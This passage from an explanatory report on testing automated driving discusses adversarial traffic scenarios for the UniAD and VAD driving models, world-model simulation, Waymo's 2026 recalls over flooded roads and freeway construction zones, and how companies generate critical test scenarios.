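Both approaches have to balance likelihood against danger, which can conflict sharply, as in the earlier cut-in example. The gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 5, and the car crashes below 10 metres. If $D$ is the number of metres by which a gap falls short of 30, guidance moves the centre of the curve to $30 - 25\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the centre is 25 metres, and about one sample in 740 crashes. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the centre is 10 metres and half the samples crash, but a 10-metre gap is about one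 three-thousandth as likely as a 30-metre one. A plausibility filter that discarded every gap less than a thousandth as likely as a 30-metre gap would remove all gaps shorter than 11.4 metres, including every crash.

The prior is also least reliable for the rare situations where testers need it most. A set of 1,000 recorded cut-ins would have only about a 3% chance of containing a gap below 10 metres, so the model's probability for such a gap is an extrapolation. The model will give a low probability both to impossible events, such as a car jumping sideways, and to possible events missing from the recordings, such as a car reversing out of a closed slip road, so testers can't tell from the probability alone which events are impossible.

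Testers can reduce the conflict by choosing the rare element themselves, from crash reports or road-design manuals, and using the prior only for the rest of the scene. In the alley test, they would place the roadblock by hand and use the model to generate the ordinary traffic queuing behind it. This works as long as drivers' behaviour near the roadblock resembles something in the recordings.

### UniAD and VAD in adversarial traffic

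Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, combined a traffic prior with generated camera images to test two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop. They regard gradient searches like STRIVE's as too slow for this, so their platform picks from a fixed set of candidate paths. It runs each recorded scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the model under test drives. Before the second run, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles, each with a probability $p_i$, and the platform selects the path with the highest score:

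$$S_i = p_i \, c_i^{w_c} \, e^{-w_j J_i}, \qquad c_i = \gamma^{\,t_i - 1}$$

Here, $t_i$ is the time step at which the path would first hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle drove as it did in the first run. $J_i$ measures abrupt acceleration, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are weights.

The formula gives earlier collisions higher scores. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $w_c$ is 1, and two paths are equally smooth, a path with a 5% probability and a collision at step 5 scores 0.033, while a path with a 20% probability and a collision at step 20 scores 0.027. The early collision leaves the ego vehicle less time to react, and the study includes no check on whether any driver could have avoided it.

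The tests covered more than 500 recorded scenes. The driving score in the table combines safety, progress and comfort with the share of the route completed.

| Measure | UniAD, recorded traffic | UniAD, adversarial traffic | VAD, recorded traffic | VAD, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Scenes completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
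| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

The two models' driving scores fell by 48% and 45% in adversarial traffic. UniAD was clearly ahead in recorded traffic, but VAD completed about five more scenes out of 500 in adversarial traffic. That difference of one percentage point is too small to show which model handles danger better.

Some of the drop may come from the generated images. Geng and colleagues found that UniAD's object-detection score was 37.93 on photographs of real scenes and 18.46 on generated versions of them. They attribute the failures to the traffic, not image quality, and point to a scene that both models passed until the adversarial vehicle appeared. The first runs partly support this, because both models completed over 80% of scenes with generated images. But a badly drawn vehicle matters much more when it is on a collision course. Repeating the adversarial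 runs with a better and a worse image generator would show how much of the drop depends on the images.

The models also received new images only twice a second, which delays any reaction. The results are good evidence that both models drive much worse on this platform when one vehicle behaves aggressively, but they don't show how many of the extra collisions come from faults an engineer could fix.

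### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will develop and generates the sensor data directly, for example the next camera images given the recent ones and the car's latest action. Engineers can use one to simulate weather or objects that nobody has modelled by hand. However, according to Geng and colleagues, world models often allow only weak control over the surrounding vehicles, while an adversarial test requires each vehicle to be in a particular place. An aimed test has the same requirement, because if the roadblock at the end of the wide road shifts or fades as the car approaches, the team is no longer running the alley test.

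Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 without benchmark results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the model's simulated sensor data match what Waymo's cars would record, or how often a driving failure in simulation would also happen on a real street.

Realistic-looking images are not enough to show that the failures are real. Images from the UniAD and VAD platform scored better on standard measures of visual realism than images from two earlier generators, but UniAD detected objects only about half as well in them as in photographs. A more useful benchmark would run the same driving software on real recordings and on generated versions of them, and report how often its decisions differ.

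### What Waymo's recalls reveal about earlier testing

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern conditions that most people would call corner cases. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a product must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, so Waymo wrote the accounts of events in these recall reports.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and concerns flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water as potentially impassable and slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if higher-speed roads were likely to flood. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required an amended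 report.

The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it noticed the water. The fault was in how it responded on higher-speed roads, so a targeted test would have needed a flooded higher-speed road and a check on whether the car stopped.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns freeway construction zones. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

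The report gives two possible reasons for the May events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In both cases, an observer sees a car driving between cones. An aimed test must treat them as different target conditions, because the first requires a scene in which the software fails to recognise the construction zone, while the second requires a recognised construction zone and another hazard that the planner rates as worse, as in the choice between the alley and the wide road.

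These documents show that the conditions occurred in service and that whatever Waymo did beforehand had not prevented the failures. Five events happened on one day and seven cars made a similar mistake on another, which suggests that the failures didn't depend on a perfectly timed coincidence. The May events came after a first round of measures, which evidently did not cover every way a car could enter a closed lane.

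Neither report describes earlier testing. Waymo may never have simulated these scenes, may have simulated them and seen the cars pass, or may have seen a failure and judged the risk acceptable. The reports also don't mention the Waymo World Model, so the recalls are not evidence for or against it.

The vehicle counts also don't measure how often the cars failed. All 3,871 vehicles had the defect because they ran the same kind of software. The report describes 13 entries into construction zones and mentions others without counting them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of zones the cars handled correctly.

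### Which methods companies use

Song and colleagues held workshops with practitioners at one company, which the study doesn't name. Two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. Carmakers publish little about their testing, so the practitioners' views are useful even from a single company. They commented on 17 research papers, 16 of which propose ways to generate critical scenarios.

The company already uses methods similar to subset simulation, which is related to multilevel splitting. It also bases tests on recorded drives and tries to cover as many kinds of situation as possible. It was moving from fixed scenarios towards simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and was using vision-language models to extract scenarios from recordings.

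Realism strongly influenced the practitioners' opinions. They preferred methods that learn from real traffic or constrain the search, and they thought highly of Li and colleagues' approach, which calculates the hardest scenarios a car can still manage. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They were interested in the image generator from the UniAD and VAD platform and asked about extending it to LiDAR, but worried about the whole system's complexity.

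Some obstacles are mundane. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't fully search or modify, and its tools don't yet support large numbers of arbitrary simulations. A method such as AutoFuzz, which mutates scenarios thousands of times, requires scenarios that can be modified and tools that can run many simulations. Even the techniques already in use become difficult when a scenario has many parameters.

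Five practitioners also rated 12 open questions from 1 to 5 for importance. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2, behind only two questions about testing end-to-end models, which scored 4.4 each. Research could help most here by carrying out the four-cell comparison of simulated and real results. That comparison needs a track, a car and a few hundred repeated runs more than another search algorithm.
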